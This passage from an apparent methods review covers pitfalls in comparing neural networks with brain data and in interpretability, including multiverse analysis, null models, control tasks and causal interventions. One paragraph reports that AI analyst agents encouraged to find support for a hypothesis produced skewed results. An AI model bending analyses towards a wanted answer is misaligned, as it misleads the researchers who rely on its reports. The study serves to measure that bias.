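A regression from the model to the recording would explain 90% of the variance. The same model could look almost perfect in one paper and clearly flawed in another, and a reader who saw only the 0.99 would not know that the model lacks what the task requires.

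Cloos and colleagues also found such disagreements between measures when they compared real models, networks trained on the monkeys' tasks, with the recordings. The choice of measure affected which networks looked most brain-like and whether they beat simple baselines.

Other choices can matter more than the measure. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) tested whether trained speech models reproduce the acoustic arrangement of vowels better than simple sound features do. The study used vowels because phoneticians can measure their correct arrangement directly from the sound. Across 15 languages, the difference between the models and the simple features had the same sign under RSA, CKA and Procrustes. But switching to a different set of the same number of vowels changed that difference by 0.146 on average, and the difference itself was only 0.0545. The count of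 1,152 does not include the choice of stimuli.

Decisions about preparing the data also seem important in economics. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Pörtner reports on 146 teams that estimated the same effect. Giving the teams a shared research design drove their results further apart, partly because some teams didn't follow it correctly. Then limiting how they could clean and prepare the data brought the results closer together.

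### Running every defensible analysis

In a multiverse analysis, a researcher runs every defensible analysis of the existing data and reports all the results. The usual plot orders the results from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one, so readers can see which choices affect the result.

Leutenegger had earlier reported that an untrained network matched the primary visual cortex better than a trained one. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) reanalysed the recordings with 36 combinations of distance measure and normalisation (ways of centring or rescaling the data). Some combinations were mathematically identical, which left 28 distinct analyses. The untrained network was clearly ahead in five and clearly behind in nine, and the other 14 were inconclusive.

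The spread of results led Leutenegger to the cause. Some voxels respond more strongly than others whatever the picture. If the analyst leaves this shared pattern in the data, correlation distance tends to treat any two pictures that evoke strong responses as similar. The untrained network's distances also depended heavily on response strength, so they matched the brain distances. Subtracting the shared pattern reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Leutenegger predicted that leaving the pattern in would produce the same lead in a second dataset, and it did for all eight people. With that dataset's standard normalisation, none of the 28 analyses favoured the untrained network.

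Counting the analyses as votes would be a mistake. Before Leutenegger merged the duplicates, the untrained network was clearly ahead in 13 analyses and behind in nine. Merging them reversed the majority without changing the data. It was more useful to identify the choice responsible for the differences between analyses, and often there is just one. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 AI agents tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data, and one choice could account for nearly all the variation in their estimates.

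Multiverse analysis also treats every included analysis as correct, an assumption that *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* makes explicit. This assumption is false if the set includes shuffled splits of slow fMRI recordings or the mistaken models from the 70-team study. Modrák (2026), in *Multiverse analysis, abdication of responsibility and manufacturing of doubt*, warns that researchers can use the method to avoid committing to a conclusion, and that critics can use it to make a sound result look doubtful. Modrák proposes judging a multiverse by its worst analysis and treating a large number of analyses as a weakness. By that standard, 1,152 analyses are a reason for suspicion until the researcher has justified each option. The rule is strict, but it discourages researchers from padding a multiverse with doubtful analyses when a short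 list of well-defended ones would be more informative.

A list of analysis choices can also be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that Bertran and colleagues sorted AI analysts' choices into a fixed set of categories, and that about a third of the 1,120 items didn't fit. The phrase "every defensible analysis" therefore covers only the analyses somebody thought of.

AI agents make it easy to run a multiverse and just as easy to search one for a wanted answer. Bertran and colleagues had AI analysts test one hypothesis on each of three datasets. They told some analysts that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to look for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, even after a separate AI auditor removed invalid work. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the prompts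 along with the code and data.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 1,152 tests, a result would need a p-value below about 0.00004. A permutation test needs at least 23,040 arrangements of the stimulus names to reach a p-value that low. Bonferroni's correction works however the tests are correlated, but when they largely repeat each other, it is too strict and may hide a real match.

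A better method for correlated analyses is to shuffle the stimulus names, run all 1,152 analyses on the shuffled data and keep only the best result. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how good the best result tends to be by chance. If the real best result beats 95% of the shuffled ones, it passes. The shuffled analyses are correlated in the same way as the real ones, so the threshold accounts for the correlation. Scores from different measures need a common scale first, such as p-values, or the best result will always come from the measure with the largest numbers.

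Both corrections cover only the analyses the researcher reports. They also account only for chance, so a match driven by sentence length can pass even the strictest threshold.

### Separate data and hidden labels

A researcher can avoid both double dipping and correcting for tests of 48 layers by choosing the layer on one part of the data and testing only that layer on another. Höfling and colleagues chose the best layer for each model and brain area using responses to 1,000 videos, then reported that layer's score on 102 other videos.

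The method uses up data, and with few stimuli the choice of layer will be unreliable. It also works only if the researcher doesn't use the test data until every other choice is final. Someone who checks the test score, changes the distance measure and checks again is using the test data as training data.

Blinded analysis leaves all the data available but hides whatever would reveal the result. A colleague could rename the trained and untrained networks "A" and "B", or shuffle the stimulus names in the brain recordings. The analyst then chooses the exclusion rule, the normalisation and the measure using criteria such as the reliability of the recordings. When these choices are final, the colleague reveals the labels and the analyst runs the comparison once. The analyst can still choose poorly, but can't choose an option because it favours the result they hope for.

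An analyst may recognise an untrained network from its activations even when its label is hidden. Shuffling the stimulus names also prevents the analyst from checking for confounds such as sentence length until the colleague restores them. Blinding doesn't help a researcher who has already seen the results. Leutenegger's main analysis followed a written plan, but Leutenegger says it was not blind because some results for all three participants were already known. A researcher in that situation needs new recordings, preferably with the analysis preregistered before anyone collects them.

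## Choosing null models and positive controls

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001 for a response to the photographs, including several in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. About eight voxels should pass by chance, and smoothing the images, a routine step, makes neighbouring voxels tend to pass together. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a threshold of 0.25.

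The salmon was a null model, a system that lacks the property of interest and goes through the same analysis as the real subject. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, released in December 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses networks with random weights as its null model. In one test, the researchers gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in its activations still correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. The paper also lists work by other groups in which most of the field's standard methods, including some that alter the network, produced plausible explanations of random networks.

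Correcting for multiple tests would remove BERT's correlations, as it removed the salmon's, but not a result that is far better than chance in both trained and random networks.

### Better than chance or better than an untrained network

Suppose a probe predicts the mood of a review from a trained network's activations and is right 75% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. With 1,000 test reviews, the standard error of a guesser's score is about 1.6 points, so a 25-point lead is too large to be luck.

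Now suppose the same probe averages 70% on networks with the same architecture but random weights. This can happen because a random network still gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different vectors, and its layers mix these vectors without erasing the difference. The probe only has to learn which vectors go with bad reviews. The trained network's lead is now only five points. If the random networks' scores have a standard deviation of three points, about one in 20 of them would do as well as the trained network.

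The comparison with random networks is the better test because it checks whether training added information about the reviews, which is usually what the researcher wants to claim. The comparison with chance only checks whether the activations carry any such information, which hardly anyone would doubt.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran this comparison on BERT with 1,000 review sentences and 100 random versions of the network. Every layer of the trained network predicted a sentence's mood far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random versions, though the later layers came closer. For probes that identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

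### What each null rules out

A good null shares everything with the real network except the property in the claim. Different claims therefore need different nulls.

| Null | What it keeps | What the match can't be due to if the real network clearly beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels or stimulus names | The activations and the amount of fitting | Chance and overfitting |
| Untrained weights | The architecture and the input | The architecture, or structure already in the input |
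| Random features of equal dimension | The number of features | Having many features to fit |
| Time-shifted features | The real activations, at the wrong moments | Slow drift in both signals |
| Word-level baseline | Which words appear | Single words without their context |
| Network trained on another domain | The architecture and the experience of being trained | Training as such |
| Network built on a rival theory | The task | Being good at the task |

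To make time-shifted features, the researcher shifts the activations relative to the brain recording, for example by a minute, and wraps the end around to the start. The shifted features change as slowly as the originals but no longer line up with what the listener heard.

Brain regions can also serve as a null. *Topoformer* (2025) compared a language model with the brain's language regions and with regions that control movement. The match was much weaker in the movement regions. An untrained version of the model matched the language regions somewhat, but the match varied widely between people and was not significant. The movement regions complement the untrained model as a null because a model that matched every region equally well might only be tracking the person's alertness.

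A null can also show how much of a score is unrelated to the claimed match. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained language models to make their geometry more like that of fMRI recordings of people reading 627 sentences. In one comparison, this raised the similarity score CKA from 0.10 to 0.34, with a noise ceiling of 0.54. Rahbar then trained models on shuffled recordings or noise, which did not correspond to the sentences. These models still scored up to 0.31 against the real recordings, perhaps because training towards any target of that shape spreads a model's activity over more directions.

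The brain-specific part of the score was statistically significant but only 0.03 to 0.07. A reader who saw only the rise from 0.10 to 0.34 would have thought it several times larger. Rahbar also gives a rule for estimating part of this problem before training a model. A shuffled target with $k$ dimensions and $n$ sentences scores about $k/n$ against the original, which is about 0.20 for 128 dimensions and 627 sentences.

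### Counting the null runs

To turn the comparison into a significance test, a researcher runs the whole analysis on $B$ null networks and counts the number $b$ that do at least as well as the real one. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}.$$

The 1s count the real network itself. If it were no different from the null networks, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would come first out of 20 one time in 20. So if none of 19 random networks does as well as the real one, $p = 1/20 = 0.05$. If three of 99 random networks do as well, $p = 4/100 = 0.04$.

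Comparing a trained network with a single untrained one can't give a p-value below 0.5, however large the gap between them. A very large gap is still informative if other work has shown that untrained networks vary little, but the researcher then relies on that work and should cite it.

The null runs must also be independent. Twelve layers of one random network are not 12 null runs, because they share the same random weights. Assuming independence changed the result of a separate experiment by Rahbar on 17 languages. Rahbar added a direction learned from one language to a model's activations while it read another, and tested whether this helped less when the languages were less alike. Treating the 272 ordered pairs of languages as independent gave $p = 0.0006$. Shuffling the 17 languages instead, which accounts for each language appearing in 32 pairs, gave $p = 0.155$.

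The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. If untrained networks all score between 69.8% and 70.2%, a trained network at 71% beats them all, but its advantage of about one point may still be too small to matter.

### Labels that a probe can only memorise

The nulls so far replace the network or the brain data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed replacing the task instead. Their data had 45 part-of-speech labels. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of these labels to each word in the vocabulary, so "dog" might have label 17 wherever it appeared. A probe can learn the random labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

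One study tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, and on an untrained network that used random weights to mix ELMo's fixed vectors for single words.

| Network and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1, small neural network as probe | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 1, linear probe | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear probe | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
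| Untrained network, linear probe | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The two probes on ELMo's layer 1 are almost equally accurate, but the more flexible one can memorise nearly any labelling of the vocabulary. The flexible probe's 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo organises grammar.

The last two rows show that the two nulls lead to different conclusions. On real labels, ELMo's second layer beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points, which suggests that it learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But the probe was worse at memorising words from that layer, so it must have relied more on something other than the word's identity. Hewitt and Liang reasonably conclude that the layer contains grammatical information that emerged from training, which means that two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways. When a trained network only ties with an untrained one,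 accuracy alone can't establish what training added, and training may still have added something.

The untrained network's selectivity was 20.6. High selectivity, which Barez and colleagues describe as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property, can therefore occur in a network that has not learned the property from context.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption, which control tasks rely on, that random labels can't be in the representation. Its method, which prompts a language model to label words, scored 74.48% on the random labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method tested, although the paper's other evidence suggested otherwise. Any representation that identifies the word contains enough information to determine its random label, so success on the control task depends partly on the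 representation and not only on the probe.

Hewitt and Liang's random labels detect only memorisation of words. A probe that could exploit a different cue needs a control designed around that cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the researchers copied internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into another run and trained probes to predict which copies would work. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore gave all the states at each position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they must have detected more than position.

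### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding together a few patterns from a large collection. Researchers hope that each pattern, or latent, stands for one concept the model uses. To label thousands of latents, they have a language model read passages that activate each one and write an explanation, such as "words about the sea". They then test whether the explanation helps a language model pick out the words that activated the latent. A high score on this test is supposed to mean the latent is interpretable.

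In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this procedure to the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to randomised versions of them. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, so the autoencoders had found "interpretable" latents even in networks that had learned nothing.

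The group also tried a much weaker null, giving the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared. The scores fell close to chance only with this null. It seems that latents can get good explanations as long as each word has a consistent vector, which a random network also provides. A paper that used only the weak null would have reported a clear success.

A different measure did separate the networks. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

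$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $i$. A latent that responds only to "sea" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks it stayed low, because most latents were tied to one token or a few.

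Heap and colleagues show that a high average score can't establish that autoencoders find something real in trained models. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real. The usual scores did distinguish trained from random networks somewhat in the smaller Pythia models, and an earlier group had found that the scores worked well in one-layer transformers.

Their experiments also show that "a random network" can mean several things. One version used Pythia's weights from before training. Another drew new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and on several measures it was more like the trained model. Using only the first version would have exaggerated the effect of training, because part of the difference came from the overall size of the weights.

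### Models that learned something other than English

Comparing a trained language model with an untrained network can't show whether a match with the brain requires training on language or just training of any kind. In the study that found brain scores persisted after a reduction in dimensions, Parra also tested three transformers trained on protein sequences. Like several of the language models, they had learned to fill in missing parts of a sequence. On 243 sentences read by six people, the protein models' brain scores were at most 0.03, while the lowest score for a model trained on text was 0.23.

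Parra concluded that the match is specific to human language. The gap is large, but the null was probably too easy to beat. A protein model's vocabulary consists mainly of letters that stand for amino acids, so the model receives a badly garbled version of an English sentence. Even an untrained language model has a separate vector for each common word. The protein models' failure may therefore reflect how the sentences were encoded rather than what the models learned.

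Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, avoided this problem by training 25 small language models with the same tokenizer. Five learned from simple English stories and 20 from code in four forms, ranging from Python to machine code. Three more models had random weights. The scores below are correlations with held-out recordings, averaged over all layers so that nobody could pick a favourable layer.

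| Recordings | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages read in a scanner (fMRI) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| 1,000 single sentences (fMRI) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Spoken stories (fMRI) | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Sentences read word by word (ECoG) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Models trained on code scored 0.266, but the random networks scored 0.274 on the same recordings, so we can't infer from the code models' score that programming languages and English share some deep structure. Models trained on English scored higher than those trained on code on the first two sets of recordings (corrected $p < 0.001$ for both) but not on the other two.

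The comparison with random weights was less conclusive because there were only three random networks. On the first two sets, every English-trained network beat every random one. Eight networks can be divided into groups of five and three in 56 ways, and two of these separate the groups completely, one in each direction, so $p = 2/56 \approx 0.036$. In the main analysis, which corrected for 12 tests, the difference was not significant ($p = 0.145$). Code models take a lot of compute to train, but random networks need no training, and a few dozen more would probably have been enough to show whether the difference was real.

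Parra also tested which features of the English training text mattered. Replacing each content word in the training stories with its own invented word, used consistently throughout, did not lower the brain match (0.115 against 0.107 for the original stories). The models therefore did not need to know the words in the test sentences. Shuffling word order in the training text had no detectable effect either. This is evidence against the view that the English advantage comes from grammar, though small models trained on simple stories may be a poor test of that view.

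### Positive controls

A null model guards against finding a match that isn't there. A positive control is a case known to have the property, used to check that the analysis wouldn't miss it. If the analysis can't detect the property there, a negative result elsewhere means little. In the dead salmon study, a positive control would be a living person who really was judging emotions.

In a comparison between a network and a brain, one positive control is to put another person's brain recording in the network's place. Another is to add an artificial signal to the data and check that the analysis recovers it. A third is to test for an effect that must be there, such as the auditory cortex responding to the loudness of speech.

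Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, combined severe nulls with positive controls in a framework called L-PACT. L-PACT compares language models with brain recordings from three main datasets, made while people listened to speech or films. The first of its four tests checks whether the model predicts held-out recordings. The second checks whether the pattern of which brain sites the model matches better or worse resembles the pattern for another brain site. The third removes one kind of information from the model's features, such as where clauses begin and end, and checks whether only the predictions that should depend on it get worse. The fourth compares what remains with how well the brain recordings agree with each other.

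For the prediction test, the model had to beat a baseline of simple features and also the best of eight severe controls. These included random features of the same dimension, random features that changed as slowly as the real ones, time-shifted features, features computed with the words in a different order, and features with the layers swapped. The final decision multiplies six pass marks together,

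$$G = g_1\,g_2\,g_3\,g_4\,c\,\rho,$$

where $g_1$ to $g_4$ are the four tests, $c$ is survival of the severe controls and $\rho$ is replication. Each is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so a single failure makes $G$ zero.

None of the 146 comparisons passed, but looser rules would have produced many apparent matches. For example, 196 of 414 prediction scores beat the simple baseline, and 1,224 of 2,304 patterns across brain sites correlated positively with the brain's own.

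The positive controls only partly support this result. An artificial signal passed all four tests, so the tests can be passed. In one dataset, a brain recording from one session matched the pattern from another session far better than shuffled recordings did (by 0.254, interval 0.228 to 0.301). The same control failed in the second dataset, which compared different people (0.023, interval −0.015 to 0.053). Since even another person's brain recording failed there, a language model's failure is weak evidence of a mismatch. The third dataset supplied 134 of the 146 comparisons, and its positive controls were mostly simpler, such as detecting when words began.

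Other numbers in the paper also suggest that the prediction test was working poorly. Only 35 of the 414 raw prediction scores were above zero, so in most cases there was no match for the controls to explain. If the model's features had been exactly as good as the eight controls, they should have come first in about one in nine of the 196 cases that beat the baseline, or about 22 cases, but they never came first. The comparisons overlap heavily, so this could be chance, but something in the processing could also have put the real features at a disadvantage. A real-data positive control for prediction from language features would have helped to decide between these explanations.

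Requiring a match to pass all six conditions makes failure likely even when the match is real. If a real match had an independent 80% chance of passing each condition, it would pass all six only 26% of the time. Some of the controls may also remove genuine signal. Features from sentences with shuffled words still carry the words' meanings, so if a brain area responds mainly to word meaning, the control will do as well as the model because both capture this part of language. Jia acknowledges that the rule is conservative and that the controls may absorb genuine signal.

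L-PACT is also the work of a single author, Jia, who reanalysed data that others had already processed. It covers six models with at most about 1.7 billion weights. It is a useful list of tests that a strong claim should pass, but it is weak evidence that language models don't resemble brains, and Jia does not present it as such.

### When the null has the property

Critics of random-network nulls can object that an untrained network, unlike a dead salmon, still processes its input, and that its architecture shapes how it does so. A convolutional network with random weights still applies the same filters across the whole image and keeps neighbouring points together, as the early visual cortex does. Heap and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own result, that random transformers may preserve structure already present in language and the autoencoders may describe it correctly.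 If so, subtracting the untrained network's score removes part of a real similarity.

The right null model depends on the claim being tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a small Pythia model and the names of places around the world. A linear probe on the model's trained word vectors, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variance in the places' latitude and longitude. After those vectors passed through layers with random weights, the figure was about 38%. The trained layers kept it slightly higher than the random ones did, and the difference was highly significant by the last layers.

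Shuffled coordinates are the right null for the claim that the model has information about where places are, and the model beats this null easily. To support the claim that the layers build a map of the world, the model has to outperform random layers that receive the same trained word vectors. It does, but by a much smaller margin, and most of the "map" was already in the word vectors.

When a claim is about the architecture, the untrained network is what is being tested, so it can't serve as the null. Schrimpf's group suggested such a claim about the transformer architecture, and the right null there was a set of features that any system could have, such as sentence length and position. Choices in the comparison can also favour an untrained network, as the normalisation did in Leutenegger's reanalysis. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*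 (2026) traces an untrained network's lead in matching the primary visual cortex to the use of different image resolutions in training and in the comparison with the brain.

A claim that one theory of learning explains the match needs a network built on another theory for comparison. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compared small GPT models trained to predict with others trained only by reward. The analysis controlled for an untrained GPT and the length of the stimuli. The prediction-trained model matched the brain's geometry, while the reward-trained one showed no significant match even though it was good at the task. An untrained network could not have shown this, because it can't do the task. A direct test of the difference between the two models would make the case for prediction stronger, since one score can be significant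 and the other not even when the two are close.

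## Testing the claim by intervening on the network

A representation can beat every null model and still have no effect on the network's output. Suppose the output depends on two units through $y = 2a_1 + 0a_2$, and $a_2$ is 1 for nouns and 0 for verbs. A probe can read the part of speech perfectly from $a_2$, but changing $a_2$ would not change the output because its weight is 0. To learn whether a network uses some information, a researcher has to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes.

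### Removal, swapping and steering

The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a component's activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs. Averages are usually safer. If a unit normally stays between 5 and 6, setting it to 0 may disrupt later layers simply because they have never received such a value. To remove a single direction $v$ of length 1 from an activation vector $x$, the researcher computes $x - (x\cdot v)\,v$, which leaves the rest of $x$ unchanged.

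Swapping mostly avoids this problem, because it uses activations that the network has really produced. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies a component's activations from one run into the other. In the false-belief test, for example, the activations that encode Maxi's belief could come from a story about a green cupboard and go into a story about a blue one. (Swaps are also part of the evidence for the claim that Claude contains a global workspace.)

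Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations $x$, giving $x + \alpha v$, to push the network towards some property. Sofroniew and colleagues tested their emotion vectors this way. The size of $\alpha$ matters because a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output.

Removal can miss a component that matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a system that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. Setting either part to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. Someone who removed one part at a time would conclude that neither matters. Swapping in a part's value from a run on a different input can reveal its role. If the input is 0 and A's value comes from a run on 1, the output changes to 1. The opposite swap has no effect, because B is still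 1, so it is worth swapping in both directions.

### Double dissociation

Suppose a theory holds that a language model has a working memory separate from its grammar. A researcher removes a direction from the model's activations and finds that the model gets much worse at recalling lists but no worse at judging grammar. This is weak evidence for the theory, because any damage to the model might impair recall before grammar judgment.

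Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one change harms task A and spares task B, while another change does the reverse. The standard example is a pair of patients, H.M. and K.F. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, H.M. could repeat a short list of digits but couldn't form lasting new memories. K.F. could hold only one or two digits at a time but had normal long-term memory. If one kind of memory were simply more fragile than the other, that could explain one of these cases but not both.

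In a network, the researcher can also compare each change with random changes of the same size. The numbers below are invented.

| Change to the network | List recall | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 92% |
| Remove direction M | 55% | 91% |
| Remove direction G | 88% | 60% |
| Random removals of equal size (average of 99) | 86% | 89% |

Removing M lowers the recall score by 35 points and the grammar score by one, a difference of 34. If none of the 99 random removals produces a difference that large, $p = 1/100$. The researcher then repeats the test for G with the tasks reversed.

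Matching the size of two interventions may require removing different numbers of directions. When a researcher replaces the activity along a direction with its average, the mean squared change is the variance along that direction. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, a random direction carries 0.1% of the variance on average. If M carries 5%, removing one random direction is a much weaker intervention than removing M, and a fair comparison would remove about 50 random directions together.

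### The microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system whose mechanism was already known. They simulated the MOS 6502, an early home computer chip, as it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still ran. Disabling a transistor made no difference in somewhat under half of the cases and stopped all three games in about as many. Some of the other transistors stopped only one game when disabled.

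No transistor in the chip is specific to a game, although a neuroscientist with these results could report a double dissociation between Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and a game can run without some of them if it doesn't need the operations they support. Jonas and Kording tried several other standard methods, including analyzing how each transistor's activity related to the brightness of the screen. The methods revealed structure in the data but not how the chip processes information.

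The removals correctly identified which transistors each game needs, but it would be a mistake to name the transistors after the games. The same mistake is possible with direction M, which might only help the model copy earlier words. List recall needs copying and a grammar test may not, so the dissociation would be real, but "working memory" would be the wrong name for what M does. A processor differs from a brain in many ways, so a method that fails on one could still work on the other. But researchers who trust a method should be able to point to a known mechanism that it has recovered.

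### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a stricter test, because it checks what a component passes on as well as whether a task needs it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the theory. The researcher writes the cognitive theory as an algorithm with intermediate variables and assigns each variable to a part of the network. The next step is to swap that part's activations between two inputs, make the same swap in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy,

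$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer}}{\text{all swaps tried}}.$$

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the theory is that it adds the first two and then the third. A researcher suspects that a certain group of units holds the first sum. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3 but replaces the group's activations with those from a run on 4, 5 and 7, where the first two numbers sum to 9. The theory predicts that the network will now answer $9 + 3 = 12$. A rival theory is that the network adds the last two numbers first and the group holds that sum, which predicts $1 + 12 = 13$. The results in the last column are invented.

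| Input | Copied from | Theory | Rival | If the units do nothing | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 7 | 12 | 13 | 6 | 12 |
| 2, 2, 5 | 1, 3, 0 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 6, 1, 2 | 0, 3, 4 | 5 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| 3, 4, 1 | 2, 0, 6 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

The theory scores 75% and its rival 0%. However, in the second row the first sum is 4 in both inputs, so even units that do nothing would pass that test. Such units would give the theory a score of 25%.

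This baseline can be much higher when there are few possible answers. Geiger and colleagues use a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. According to the theory, the network first checks each pair separately. If each shape is drawn at random from three, a pair matches one time in three, so a swap leaves the result for the first pair unchanged with probability $(1/3)^2 + (2/3)^2 \approx 0.56$. In a network that solves the task, units with no effect on the answer would therefore score 56%, and an IIA of 60% would give almost no support for the theory.

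Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this algorithm, and it gives the right answer for all 6,561 combinations of two inputs. In a trained network, a variable seldom corresponds to particular units, so researchers look for directions in the activation space instead. Distributed alignment search, a method from the same group, learns a rotation of that space that makes swaps along a few of the new axes succeed as often as possible. Because the search optimises the score that researchers will report, they must calculate that score on swaps the search didn't use.

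### Dormant pathways

A swap can produce the predicted output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls such a route a dormant pathway. Three units are enough to create one. In the network below, the output is the weighted sum of the activations, so it always equals the input.

| Unit | Output weight | Run on 1 | Run on 5 | Run on 1 after the swap |
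|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Output | | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The researcher swaps along the direction that points equally towards the second and third units. Position along this direction depends on the sum of the two activations, which is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the swap adds 2 to each activation in the first run. The output becomes $1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$, the same as if the network had received a 5. But the output doesn't depend on the second unit, and the third is 0 for every normal input, so the swap only makes it look as though the network reads its input from this direction.

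Makelov and colleagues found this effect in language models on two tasks, recalling facts and working out who received something in a sentence. They think swaps along directions need further supporting evidence, but they don't reject them. In the example, swapping each unit by itself would expose the problem. The second unit has no influence on the output and the third is 0 in both runs, so swapping either one would not change the output.

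Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly by arguing that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the network. That is a good defense for someone who only wants to control a model, but it doesn't support the claim that the network works by a mechanism from a cognitive theory, because that mechanism has to operate when nobody is intervening.

### Non-identifiability

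An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that can pass the tests. If several incompatible explanations pass equally well, they are non-identifiable, and more data of the same kind won't help to choose between them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found an extreme case of non-identifiability in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed whether exactly one of X and Y is true.

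They first looked for circuits, subsets of the network that perform the whole task by themselves. They found 85 that made no errors, and could interpret each as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

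The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out either.

Many of these differences would not matter to a psychologist. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a theory of cognition is seldom about which units run the algorithm. The serious problem for such a theory is that two different algorithms both achieved a perfect score. It is also unclear how far the result extends to large models. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, though only up to four functions, and a language model has to compute many more. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits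 in the last few layers of a larger network that had learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

New kinds of intervention can rule out some explanations. In the example with parts A and B, the system still works if the researcher keeps only A, only B or both, so this test can't distinguish the three explanations. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out the explanation that only B matters, and doing the same with B rules out the explanation that only A does. But nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the explanations of a large network.

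### When the mapping does the computing

Rotations can only find variables that lie along straight directions. Some information in networks doesn't, and Geiger and colleagues worry that a theory of interpretation that assumes straight directions would rule out real structure. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task if the mapping between them is unrestricted.

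The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, in every layer, some pattern of activations can produce each possible answer. A flexible enough mapping can then identify both inputs from their activations, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and set the activations to a pattern that produces that answer. Because the mapping itself computes the answer, the match contains no information about how the network solves the task.

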